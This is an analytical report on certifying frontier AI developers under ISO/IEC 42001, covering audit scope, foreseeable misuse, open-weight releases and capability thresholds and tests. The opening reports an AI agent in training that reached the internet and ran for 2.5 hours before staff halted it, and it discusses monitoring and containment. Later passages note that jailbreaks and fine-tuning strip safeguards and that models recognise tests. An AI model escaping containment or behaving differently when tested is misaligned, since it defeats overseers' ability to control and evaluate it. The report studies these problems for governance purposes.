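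The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the agent quickly, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI already had a safety case, a structured argument for why the training was safe. According to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), this argument relied on the model having no route to the live internet, and on monitoring to catch the model if it found one. The assumption about internet access was wrong, though monitoring did detect the agent's behaviour.

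OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers of its network. In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also used its strongest models to look for ways through the containment.

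Another measure is a central system that can stop any research job in which a model is producing output. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the halt, and output also stops if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds and the 2.5 hours measure different things. Control Room speeds up the halt once someone has decided on it, but it doesn't help staff work out whether an alert is serious.

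OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises these measures into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI had already made an alignment evaluation mandatory before broader internal deployment of Astra, the model whose cyber abilities had led the company to tighten its research safeguards in August.

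The table compares the main measures with a product-only scope that treats the research division as a supplier.

| OpenAI's measure | Stage | Would a product-only scope reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training without internet access | Research | No |
| Attempts by its strongest models to break the containment | Research | No |
| Central system for stopping model output | Research | No |
| Safety review before staff use | Between research and staff use | No |
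| Tests of alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored | Before staff use | No |
| Monitoring for data leaving the company | Staff use | No |
| Review of alerts raised during staff use | Before release | Partly: the auditor sees the review, but not the use that led to the alerts |
| Safety review before release | Between staff use and release | Yes |
| Outside testing of the most capable models | Before release | Yes |
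| Investigation of suspicious accounts | After release | Yes |

A wider scope might not have prevented the September incident. Auditors mostly examine records and interview staff, and they would probably have missed a gap in the network that OpenAI's own security engineers had not found. But a wider scope could have given an auditor a reason to examine the response afterwards, which a product-only scope would not have done. In August, OpenAI had set a rule for its highest-priority alerts that the teams on call were expected to pause the activity if they could not conclusively rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was of that kind, and the rule had been part of a certified management system, an auditor could have asked why the agent ran for so long and whether this was a nonconformity.

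### Two scopes for the example developer

A product-only scope would be cheaper for the example developer. The company could certify the API with the staff who run it, most of whom already keep records for customers. Researchers could keep working as they do now, and the auditor would not need access to the company's most secret work. The certificate would give customers some assurance about the service they buy, including how the company handles incidents and decides on releases.

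The drawback of this scope is that auditors might never examine the most worrying models. The internal model would be out of scope, except as a tool for building the API. The new model, which is close to the biological-weapons threshold, would come into scope only when the company started preparing to sell it. If managers kept it for their own researchers because they thought it was too dangerous to sell, it would never come into scope.

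A whole-company scope would cover the new model from the start of training, as well as the internal model and the open-weight model. Before any release of the new model, the developer would have to assess the model's risks, assign responsibility for them, decide on safeguards for the weights and for staff access, and keep records of these decisions. The developer would still choose its own risk criteria, so these requirements wouldn't guarantee good decisions.

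Covering research and internal use is a lot more work. Research teams would need procedures that keep up with their experiments, and auditors would need both technical knowledge and access to sensitive information. A serious failure in research could also threaten the certificate that API customers rely on, which gives managers a reason to keep research out of scope. The safeguards may also be expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it monitored. The standard does not require monitoring on that scale, but a developer that takes the risks of internal use seriously may decide it needs something similar.

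There is a reasonable case for starting with a narrow scope. An audit lasts a limited number of days, and an auditor who spends them all on one service can examine its records closely, interview the people who run it and test whether they follow the procedures. In the same time, an auditor covering a whole frontier developer might do little more than read its policies. Research controls also change quickly, as OpenAI's did between August and November, and a company may reasonably want to settle them before an audit. It can widen the scope later without starting again, because a certification body can assess the added activities during a surveillance audit, the smaller check that normally takes place each year.

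But this argument would also support a small scope other than the API. The example developer could start with internal deployment, including the review a model must pass before staff can use it. That scope would be narrow enough to audit in depth, and it would cover the internal model, as well as the new one if staff are going to use it. It would be less useful for sales, which is probably why a company would choose the API instead.

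If the developer does start with the API, it can at least commit to widening the scope later. Clause 6.2 requires an organisation to set objectives for its management system and plan who will achieve them and by when. The developer could set an objective to bring internal deployment into scope within a year and name the executive responsible. An auditor could then ask about a missed deadline, even while internal deployment was still out of scope.

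## Defining intended use and handling misuse by others

Whatever scope the example developer chooses, the developer has to state what the models in that scope are for. Much of the risk work in ISO/IEC 42001 depends on that statement.

### Where the standard relies on intended use

The standard refers to intended use at several points, all unchanged in its Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Organisations take it into account when they consider their context (clause 4.1) and determine their risks (clause 6.1.1). Control A.6.2.2 requires documented requirements for each new system, and the guidance suggests recording why the organisation is building it. Annex B also suggests considering how well test data represent the intended domain of use. A developer could follow all of this and test a model thoroughly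 for its intended uses without ever checking for unwanted abilities.

Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that people use an AI system according to its intended uses, but it does not clearly oblige a developer to police its customers. The stated objective of A.9 is that the organisation itself uses AI responsibly, so at the example developer the control covers engineers who work with the internal model.

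A.10.4 requires the organisation's approach to take account of customers' expectations and needs. The guidance allows a supplier to treat a risk by giving customers information so that they can deal with it themselves. For example, the supplier should tell customers if a system is valid only for a certain domain. That helps honest customers avoid mistakes, but it does not stop a customer who wants to cause harm.

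### What clause 6.1.4 requires on misuse

Clause 6.1.4 requires the impact assessment to determine the potential consequences of a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" for individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must then consider the results in its risk assessment. A company that assessed only intended uses would have a nonconformity.

Annex B goes a little further. It advises organisations to analyse how people could misuse their systems to harm society, and to consider foreseeable misuse when deciding what to tell users. If people start using a system in ways nobody anticipated, the organisation should consider whether those uses are appropriate.

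So the standard does address misuse, but it offers little help in identifying the worst misuses and requires little once a developer has identified them. Its own list of definitions does not include foreseeable misuse. The examples in Annex B include election interference, deepfakes and blocked access to loans or insurance, but not weapons or cyberattacks. The security threats it names, such as data poisoning and model stealing, are attacks on AI systems, not attacks that use them. Annex C's sources of risk include faulty hardware and immature technology, but not malicious users.

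The standard's subcommittee, SC 42, has acknowledged part of this gap. In October 2024 it circulated a proposal for new guidance, ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), which states that ISO/IEC 42001 provides no controls related to the risks of generative AI. One of those risks is that malicious users without specialised training could obtain knowledge about malware or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The proposal has an obvious reason to emphasise gaps in existing documents, but Annex A confirms that the standard has no such controls.

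ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is a guide to impact assessments, with an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 42001. The guide's sub-clause on system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse is less than a page long.

An auditor could still use clause 6.1.4 to insist that the impact assessment cover misuse for biological weapons. The example developer's safety framework names these weapons, so the company has foreseen that misuse and cannot leave it out. The auditor would find it harder to object to a weak response, because the company decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

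### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and it can gain new ones after release even if the model itself doesn't change. A customer might connect it to laboratory software, or find a way of prompting it that makes it much better at a task. Ziosi and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that frontier capabilities depend on context, prompting, tools and the systems around a model, which makes misuse particularly hard to anticipate.

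Foreseeable misuse also includes both carelessness and deliberate attacks. A careless user might paste a model's legal citations into a court filing without checking them. The developer can estimate how often that happens, add a warning and see whether the problem becomes less common. An attacker, however, adapts to the safeguards. If the model refuses a question about a pathogen, the attacker can rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking parts or pose as a vaccine researcher. Past frequency is a poor guide to deliberate misuse because attackers change their methods as the defences change, and one success may be enough to cause serious harm.

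The developer may also never deal with the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use. An API customer might build a tutoring app and sell it to schools. The developer sees the app's requests but may know nothing about the pupils or what teachers have told them. Control A.10.2 requires the developer to ensure that responsibilities are allocated among everyone involved, but doesn't specify who should have which. ISO/IEC identified this as another gap in 2024, and warned against making people responsible for risks at a stage they cannot control.

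Barrett and colleagues sensibly propose that, for general-purpose models, an organisation should take on a risk management task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more of either than others in the value chain. For the tutoring app, the customer should handle the risks to pupils that depend on their age and how the school uses the product. The developer should assess whether the model can help make a biological weapon, because a small software company has neither the experts nor the access needed for that assessment.

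Ziosi and colleagues agree that an organisation has to make intended use explicit, as the standard requires, but argue that decision-makers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Developers publish model cards and system cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, but adoption is uneven.

They classify this neglect of misuse as a failure of implementation, by which they mean that experts broadly agree on what to do and that it fits established risk management. If they are right, clause 6.1.4 could work reasonably well for developers that put in the effort. They are more pessimistic about setting boundaries for models that are modular, reused in many settings and embedded in complex supply chains, which they think challenges traditional risk management itself. They also criticise frontier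 frameworks for concentrating on what a model can do and paying less systematic attention to how people get access to it.

### Two impact assessments of the new model

Suppose the example developer wants to sell API access to its new model, which is close to the biological-weapons threshold. Clause 6.1.4 requires an impact assessment but lets the company choose the method.

One team starts from uses. It groups what customers do with the current flagship model under headings such as coding, customer service, tutoring and scientific research. For tutoring, it considers the pupils' ages, the effect of wrong answers, and cheating as the obvious misuse. For customer service, it notices that a pharmacy chain's chatbot might start answering questions about drug doses. The team can talk to customers, read complaints and turn what it learns into instructions and limits.

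Biological weapons fit badly into this assessment. The nearest heading is scientific research, where the developer intends to help biologists. Someone planning an attack would ask many of the same questions as a student, so the description of the use does not distinguish between them. It also would not show how much the model helps someone who could not succeed without it.

Another team starts from the model's capabilities and asks who might want to abuse each one, and how they would get access. For the attackers, it could borrow a scheme from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI. Its four tiers are:

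- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on examples they choose, using a single server
- professional teams, who can retrain a model fully and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, with expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own

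For the API, the team would test how often an ordinary user with published jailbreaks gets useful help with a pathogen. It would also have to consider a well-resourced actor who steals the weights and so bypasses the API's filters. The assessment would therefore have to cover the security of the research cluster, which a team working from customer uses would have no reason to examine.

But the second team could easily miss the pharmacy chatbot, because a chatbot can give a wrong dose without an attacker or a dangerous capability. The team could miss a hiring product that ranks women lower for the same reason. It might also have little to report about which groups are harmed, although clause 6.1.4 specifically requires that information. And it can only examine capabilities and attackers that someone has thought of.

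The standard allows the developer to combine the two methods, and a frontier developer probably needs both. It would make sense to assess capabilities and attackers first, while the model is still in training, because the findings could lead the developer to stop a release or change the safeguards. The developer can assess uses closer to launch, when it knows more about its customers.

### Which controls survive an open-weight release

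The example developer's open-weight model is a harder case because many of the standard's controls assume that somebody can observe and change the system while people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible, and malicious users can also remove the safeguards more easily.

In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

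The table compares what the example developer can do under each control on its API with what it can still do after releasing weights.

| Control | On the API | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6 Monitoring | Watch how the model performs and look for abuse | Study public reports and modified copies on hosting sites |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Record requests and answers | Nothing for copies that others run |
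| A.6.2.6 Repairs and updates | Fix the model for all customers at once | Publish a fix that users can ignore |
| A.6.2.7 Plan for failures, such as a rollback | Restore an older version or switch off a feature | Stop offering the model, while existing copies keep working |
| A.10.2 Customer terms | Enforce a contract and close accounts | Attach a licence, with no account to close |
| A.8.2 Information for users | Give customers documentation | Publish the documentation with the weights |
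| A.8.3 Reports of harm | Run a reporting channel | Run the same channel |
| A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5 Tests and release criteria | Test before launch, and again later | Test before release, when the results can still prevent it |

Developers of open models can still use documentation, reporting channels and pre-release tests, but only weak forms of monitoring, updates and customer terms. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect ways to monitor an open model, such as looking for abuse of similar models behind APIs and sharing warnings with other organisations, but concede that these do not make up for the lost visibility. Licences are also weaker because people who upload a modified model do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

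Control A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while an AI system is in use, which the example developer cannot keep for a model running on a stranger's computer. In an audit, the developer could argue that the stranger is the deployer, because the guidance refers to systems that the organisation deploys. It could also exclude the control for this model in its Statement of Applicability.

An auditor might reasonably accept either answer, which would leave the developer with fewer controls on the release it can't take back. But the developer still has to add its own controls where those in Annex A are not enough. The auditor should therefore ask what the developer does instead of logging, and a good answer would have to describe something it did before release.

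### The case for releasing weights

An open-weight release can still be responsible. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model, and some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the weights. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. People can adapt open models to languages that large developers neglect, and security teams can use them to find flaws in their own software. Openness also spreads control of AI beyond a few companies and countries.

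Supporters also argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If several downloadable models can already give the same help with a pathogen, another may add little risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives some support for this argument. In OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

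Open models are now only months behind closed ones in general capability. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret. The larger gap on private tests may mean that public scores overstate what open models can do.

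If open models trail the best closed models by only months, the marginal risk of releasing a model that matches other open models seems small. A closed developer also achieves less by blocking misuse on its own API, since a comparable open model may appear within the year. But those months give governments and software companies time to prepare. Releasing the weights of the world's best model would take that time away, so the marginal-risk argument is much weaker for the example developer's new model than for an older one.

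The argument also depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers compare a model with human performance, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can rise substantially without any single release looking unacceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify a baseline, but clause 6.1.2 requires a process in which repeated risk assessments can produce comparable results. An auditor could cite this requirement to question a developer that changes its baseline whenever the old one becomes inconvenient.

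### What a developer can do before release

A developer can meet some duties on misuse before it gives up control of a model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This fits the standard's controls on selecting and preparing data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Results vary, though, and OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also still answer questions about biological threats if someone gives it a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

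Under A.6.2.4, the developer could try to fine-tune away its model's safeguards before others do, then measure what the altered model can do. Safeguards added after the main training have mostly failed such tests within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and the best lasted several hundred. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

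These tests need to cover what the most capable attacker could do, even if most users have no such skills. Tse and colleagues explain that a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download. (For the same reason, they would set capability thresholds lower for open-weight models.)

Developers can also release a model in stages, which A.6.2.5 would accommodate as part of a deployment plan. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. The company gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes partly from Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework.

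Staging does not remove a dangerous capability. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, and that it did so for six releases. Z.AI can no longer stop misuse of the downloaded model by closing accounts. This doesn't prove that releasing the model was a mistake, since defenders can use the same ability to test their systems.

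*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should tie each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and withhold any model they cannot release safely. ISO/IEC 42001 requires less. Under A.6.2.5, a developer must ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment, but the developer decides which requirements are appropriate. The EU Code, by contrast, requires adversarial testing even for open models that pose systemic risk.

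The words "foreseeable misuse" may be more useful to an auditor. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so no developer can credibly call this unforeseeable. On a fair reading of clause 6.1.4, the example developer must therefore assess how its open-weight model would behave with the safeguards removed. If the company made this assessment only after publishing the weights, clause 10.2 would require it to correct the failure, but it could not recall the weights.

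## Setting capability thresholds and tests the standard leaves open

Once the example developer has identified how people could misuse its new model, it has to decide how much dangerous capability is too much and how to measure it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to make both decisions but doesn't specify the threshold or the tests.

### What the standard requires

Clause 6.1.1 requires risk criteria that help an organisation tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition refers readers to two other standards on deciding how much risk to take.

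Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation compares each risk with its criteria, a step ISO calls "risk evaluation". This is easy to confuse with "model evaluation", which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Ziosi and colleagues explain that model evaluations belong to the earlier step of risk analysis. A test score is evidence about the risk, but the organisation still has to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

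Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures and specify criteria for their use. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Annex B suggests covering test methods, test data, release requirements and a plan for evaluating risks to people and societies. Its examples, such as poor image resolution in computer vision and background noise in speech recognition, mostly suit narrow systems. In the most specific example, an organisation chooses the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, and sets a minimum value for its system.

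The standard doesn't name any dangerous capability, prescribe a test for one or set a pass mark, and it contains no duty to stop. Unlike the EU Code, it doesn't even require developers to define risk tiers. Clause 6.1.2 calls for a realistic estimate of likelihood only "where applicable", so a developer could argue that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a biological attack and omit the estimate. If a system fails its tests, Annex B advises the organisation to reconsider the intended use, how it deals with the impacts and the performance requirements, which it could then lower.

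ISO/IEC 42001 leaves capability thresholds and tests open, so two developers with very different tolerance for risk could both conform. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which ask developers to argue that their models are safe, have a similar weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

### Thresholds in current frameworks

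Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than the standard. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how developers use two thresholds in sequence. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then uses a deployment threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the model can still be deployed.

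Anthropic's current policy has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with basic technical training, resembles the example developer's own. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Footnotes make this more precise:

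- The users are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes.
- The expertise is that of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds.
- The weapons could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Even with these details, deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes a lot of judgement. No test score corresponds to replacing a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely.

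OpenAI's highest cyber threshold is closer to being testable. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws of every severity that the software maker doesn't yet know about, and develop working attacks on them (zero-day exploits), in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. Words such as "many" are open to interpretation, but a tester could run a model against copies of such systems and see what it achieves.

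In early August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A developer that acts when it cannot rule out a capability in practice has a stricter threshold than one that waits for proof, even if both word it identically.

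### The aviation limit

Some industries state their risk criteria as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that in aviation, catastrophic failures (those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing) must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 33 years.

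This limit combines severity (a failure that could destroy the aircraft) with likelihood (the maximum rate). Engineers can check a design against it because they have records of how often parts fail. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control systems, either of which can land it, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion, which is a tenth of the limit. If both systems depend on the same pump, they are not independent, and the engineers have to include the pump in the calculation.

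AI thresholds seldom work this way. Ziosi and colleagues found that most describe a catastrophic scenario in words, without an explicit link to likelihood and consequences. It is also unclear whether a company's tiers are comparable across dangers. A model at the top tier for cyberattacks might pose much more or much less risk than one at the top tier for biology.

A simple formula for the harm from biological misuse shows why numbers are hard to produce:

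extra deaths per year = people who attempt an attack × increase in each person's chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year attempt an attack, that a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 × 10,000, or 200 extra deaths a year. With 10 attempts instead of 100, it falls to 20. With 100 attempts and a million deaths per successful attack, it rises to 20,000. Model evaluations mainly provide evidence about the increase in the chance of success, and that evidence is indirect because testers use harmless substitutes for the real task. There have been too few attacks to estimate the other numbers with much confidence.

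The Frontier Model Forum gives similar reasons for the industry's reliance on qualitative estimates. Nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates, whereas AI developers mostly depend on expert opinion. AI developers also have to anticipate future models and deliberate misuse. Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts works for aircraft, but it is less reliable for AI safeguards because an attacker who gets past one can look for a way past the next, then share the method.

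Severity alone is easier to quantify. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Unlike the aviation limit, those figures do not set how likely such an event may be before it becomes unacceptable.

### What experts want from thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how developers and governments should set and use thresholds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025, but the answers date from September and October 2024. The researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and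 just over a quarter of those who gave their sector.

Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation with open-ended questions drew 45 participants. The table shows some of the survey's results.

| Statement, in shortened form | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
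| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
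| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last statement had the lowest score in the survey, and it describes what ISO/IEC 42001 allows. Participants preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Certification provides part of what they wanted, since an outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own thresholds, but the auditor has no say in where the company sets them.

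Participants were much less sure whether thresholds should be numerical, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They moderately supported basing risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), but also agreed that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82). They were evenly split on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable.

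People from the private sector were less concerned than everyone else about the limits of model evaluations (0.67 against 1.46). They were also less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These differences are some reason for caution about letting companies set thresholds and tests alone, though they don't show which group was right.

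The results reflect the views of a selected group at one time. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are. Some participants still questioned the idea of thresholds because of measurement problems.

### What a usable model evaluation needs

Testing is easier when a system does one task. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives the example of software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. It takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so its maker can specify suitable tests in advance. A general-purpose model has a much wider range of possible inputs and outputs, so it is harder to say beforehand which abilities and risks to test for.

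Even after the example developer has decided to test for biological weapons capability, a test can underestimate what its new model can do. The model might fail a task because it refuses to help, because the tester wrote a poor prompt, or because it lacks a tool that an attacker would supply. Good elicitation removes these obstacles. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required testing to match the effort expected from potential adversaries. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 could lead a developer to test differently, since it advises that performance tests reflect real operation and use as closely as possible. That is sensible for a loan-scoring system, but ordinary use of a chatbot reveals little about what a determined attacker could get from it.

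A score also needs a baseline. If people using the model complete 60% of a set of laboratory planning tasks, the developer needs to know how many they would complete with a search engine or an older model. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's initial assessments compared a model's risks with those of 2023, while Microsoft considered the tools available at the time of the assessment, including open-weight models. Annex B helps a little by advising organisations setting performance criteria to consider how non-AI systems and processes perform.

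The developer then has to connect the score to a risk. A model might answer 90% of written virology questions correctly, but if would-be attackers usually fail at practical laboratory work, that score may be a poor measure of the danger. A human uplift study measures the danger more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Participants in the threshold survey moderately supported using such studies to set capability thresholds (0.61). They gave more support to threat models (1.05), which describe how an ability could lead to harm and so can help developers choose which tasks to test.

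The Frontier Model Forum recommends that virologists, microbiologists and others with laboratory experience help test models' biological capabilities, because they may notice dangers that AI researchers miss. An auditor could use clause 7.2, which requires competent staff, to ask who designed these tests and who interpreted the results.

Finally, someone outside the company should be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. The developer may have good reasons not to publish dangerous biological questions, but it can share them with a trusted evaluator. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require outside replication, but it does require a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and clause 9.1 requires measurement methods that ensure valid results. An auditor could at least ask whether a different team in the company would reach the same score, and how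 the developer knows the test measures what it should.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### Testing standards in preparation

SC 42, the subcommittee behind ISO/IEC 42001, is considering a standard that could make such tests easier to compare. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 to standardise generative AI testing, so that organisations in different countries can reproduce and compare results. The standard would cover benchmarking, which gives different models the same tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The proposal was up for consideration at SC 42's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, and ISO standards typically take several years of review and voting before publication.

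NIST has been drafting its own standard on AI testing. In comments from September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, which NIST could then contribute to SC 42's work. It also asked NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the system built around it. The example developer's API includes filters and monitoring, so a test through the API could show that these safeguards work, but not what someone could do with stolen weights.

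A common testing method would help auditors, who could ask a developer why it had departed from the method. But ISO/IEC 42119-8, as IDM describes it, is about how to test. A developer could follow its method exactly, publish a reproducible score showing that its model is very good at helping novices make weapons, and still decide under ISO/IEC 42001 that the risk is acceptable.

### A lax and a strict set of criteria

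The example developer's managers ask two teams to propose criteria for the new model. The teams agree on little except the kind of test they plan to run, an uplift study in which volunteers with basic scientific training attempt harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a biological weapon.

| Decision | Lax criteria | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | The release version, which refuses dangerous requests | A version trained not to refuse, with tools and expert prompting |
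| Baseline | The best competing model on sale | The tools available in 2023 |
| Limit | Volunteers score 20 percentage points above the baseline | Volunteers score 5 percentage points above the baseline |
| Unclear result | Treat the model as below the limit | Treat the model as above the limit |
| If the model exceeds the limit | Release it with extra monitoring | Stop release and further training until safeguards pass outside tests |
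| Who accepts the remaining risk | The head of product | The chief executive, after advice from outside experts |

Suppose volunteers complete 48% of the tasks with the release version and 61% with the version that does not refuse. They complete 44% with the best competing model and 35% with the tools of 2023. Under the lax criteria, the relevant difference is 48 − 44, or 4 points, and the company releases the model. Under the strict criteria, it is 61 − 35, or 26 points, and the company stops.

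Both sets of criteria could satisfy the standard. Each separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, as clause 6.1.1 requires, and gives the company a result to compare with its criteria under 6.1.2. Each can be part of a documented test plan under A.6.2.4 and of the release requirements under A.6.2.5. The head of product can approve the remaining risk if the company has designated them to do so.

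The two teams reach different outcomes because the strict team tests a less restricted model and compares it with older tools, which gives it a higher figure. The limits of 5 and 20 points, though the most obvious difference, do not explain the outcomes, because the strict team's result of 26 points would exceed the lax limit too.

An auditor has more grounds to challenge those choices than the limit itself. Users could foreseeably get past the model's refusals, so the auditor could question whether testing the release version is a valid way to assess misuse. Suppose the company agrees to test the unrestricted version but keeps the competing model as its baseline. The difference is now 61 − 44, or 17 points, which is still below the lax limit, so the improved test doesn't change the decision.

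The auditor would have a stronger case if the developer had made its safety framework part of its AI policy. Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment process to align with that policy, and the framework's threshold concerns significant help to people with basic scientific training. The developer would have to explain why a 26-point increase over 2023 tools was not significant. It could avoid this by keeping the framework out of the management system, or by defining "significant" more loosely before the audit.

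### The case for leaving the numbers open

A standard with fixed numbers would have its own problems, as Anthropic's experience shows. Its first policy, from September 2023, included a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 because it had found that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluations was too immature to justify a precise buffer. It also decided that an early threshold, for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, was too low to require stronger safeguards by itself, so reaching it would now lead to more testing instead.

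Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The company changed that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits it has been difficult to apply. ISO standards are reviewed every five years, so one that had adopted the figures of 2023 might well still contain them.

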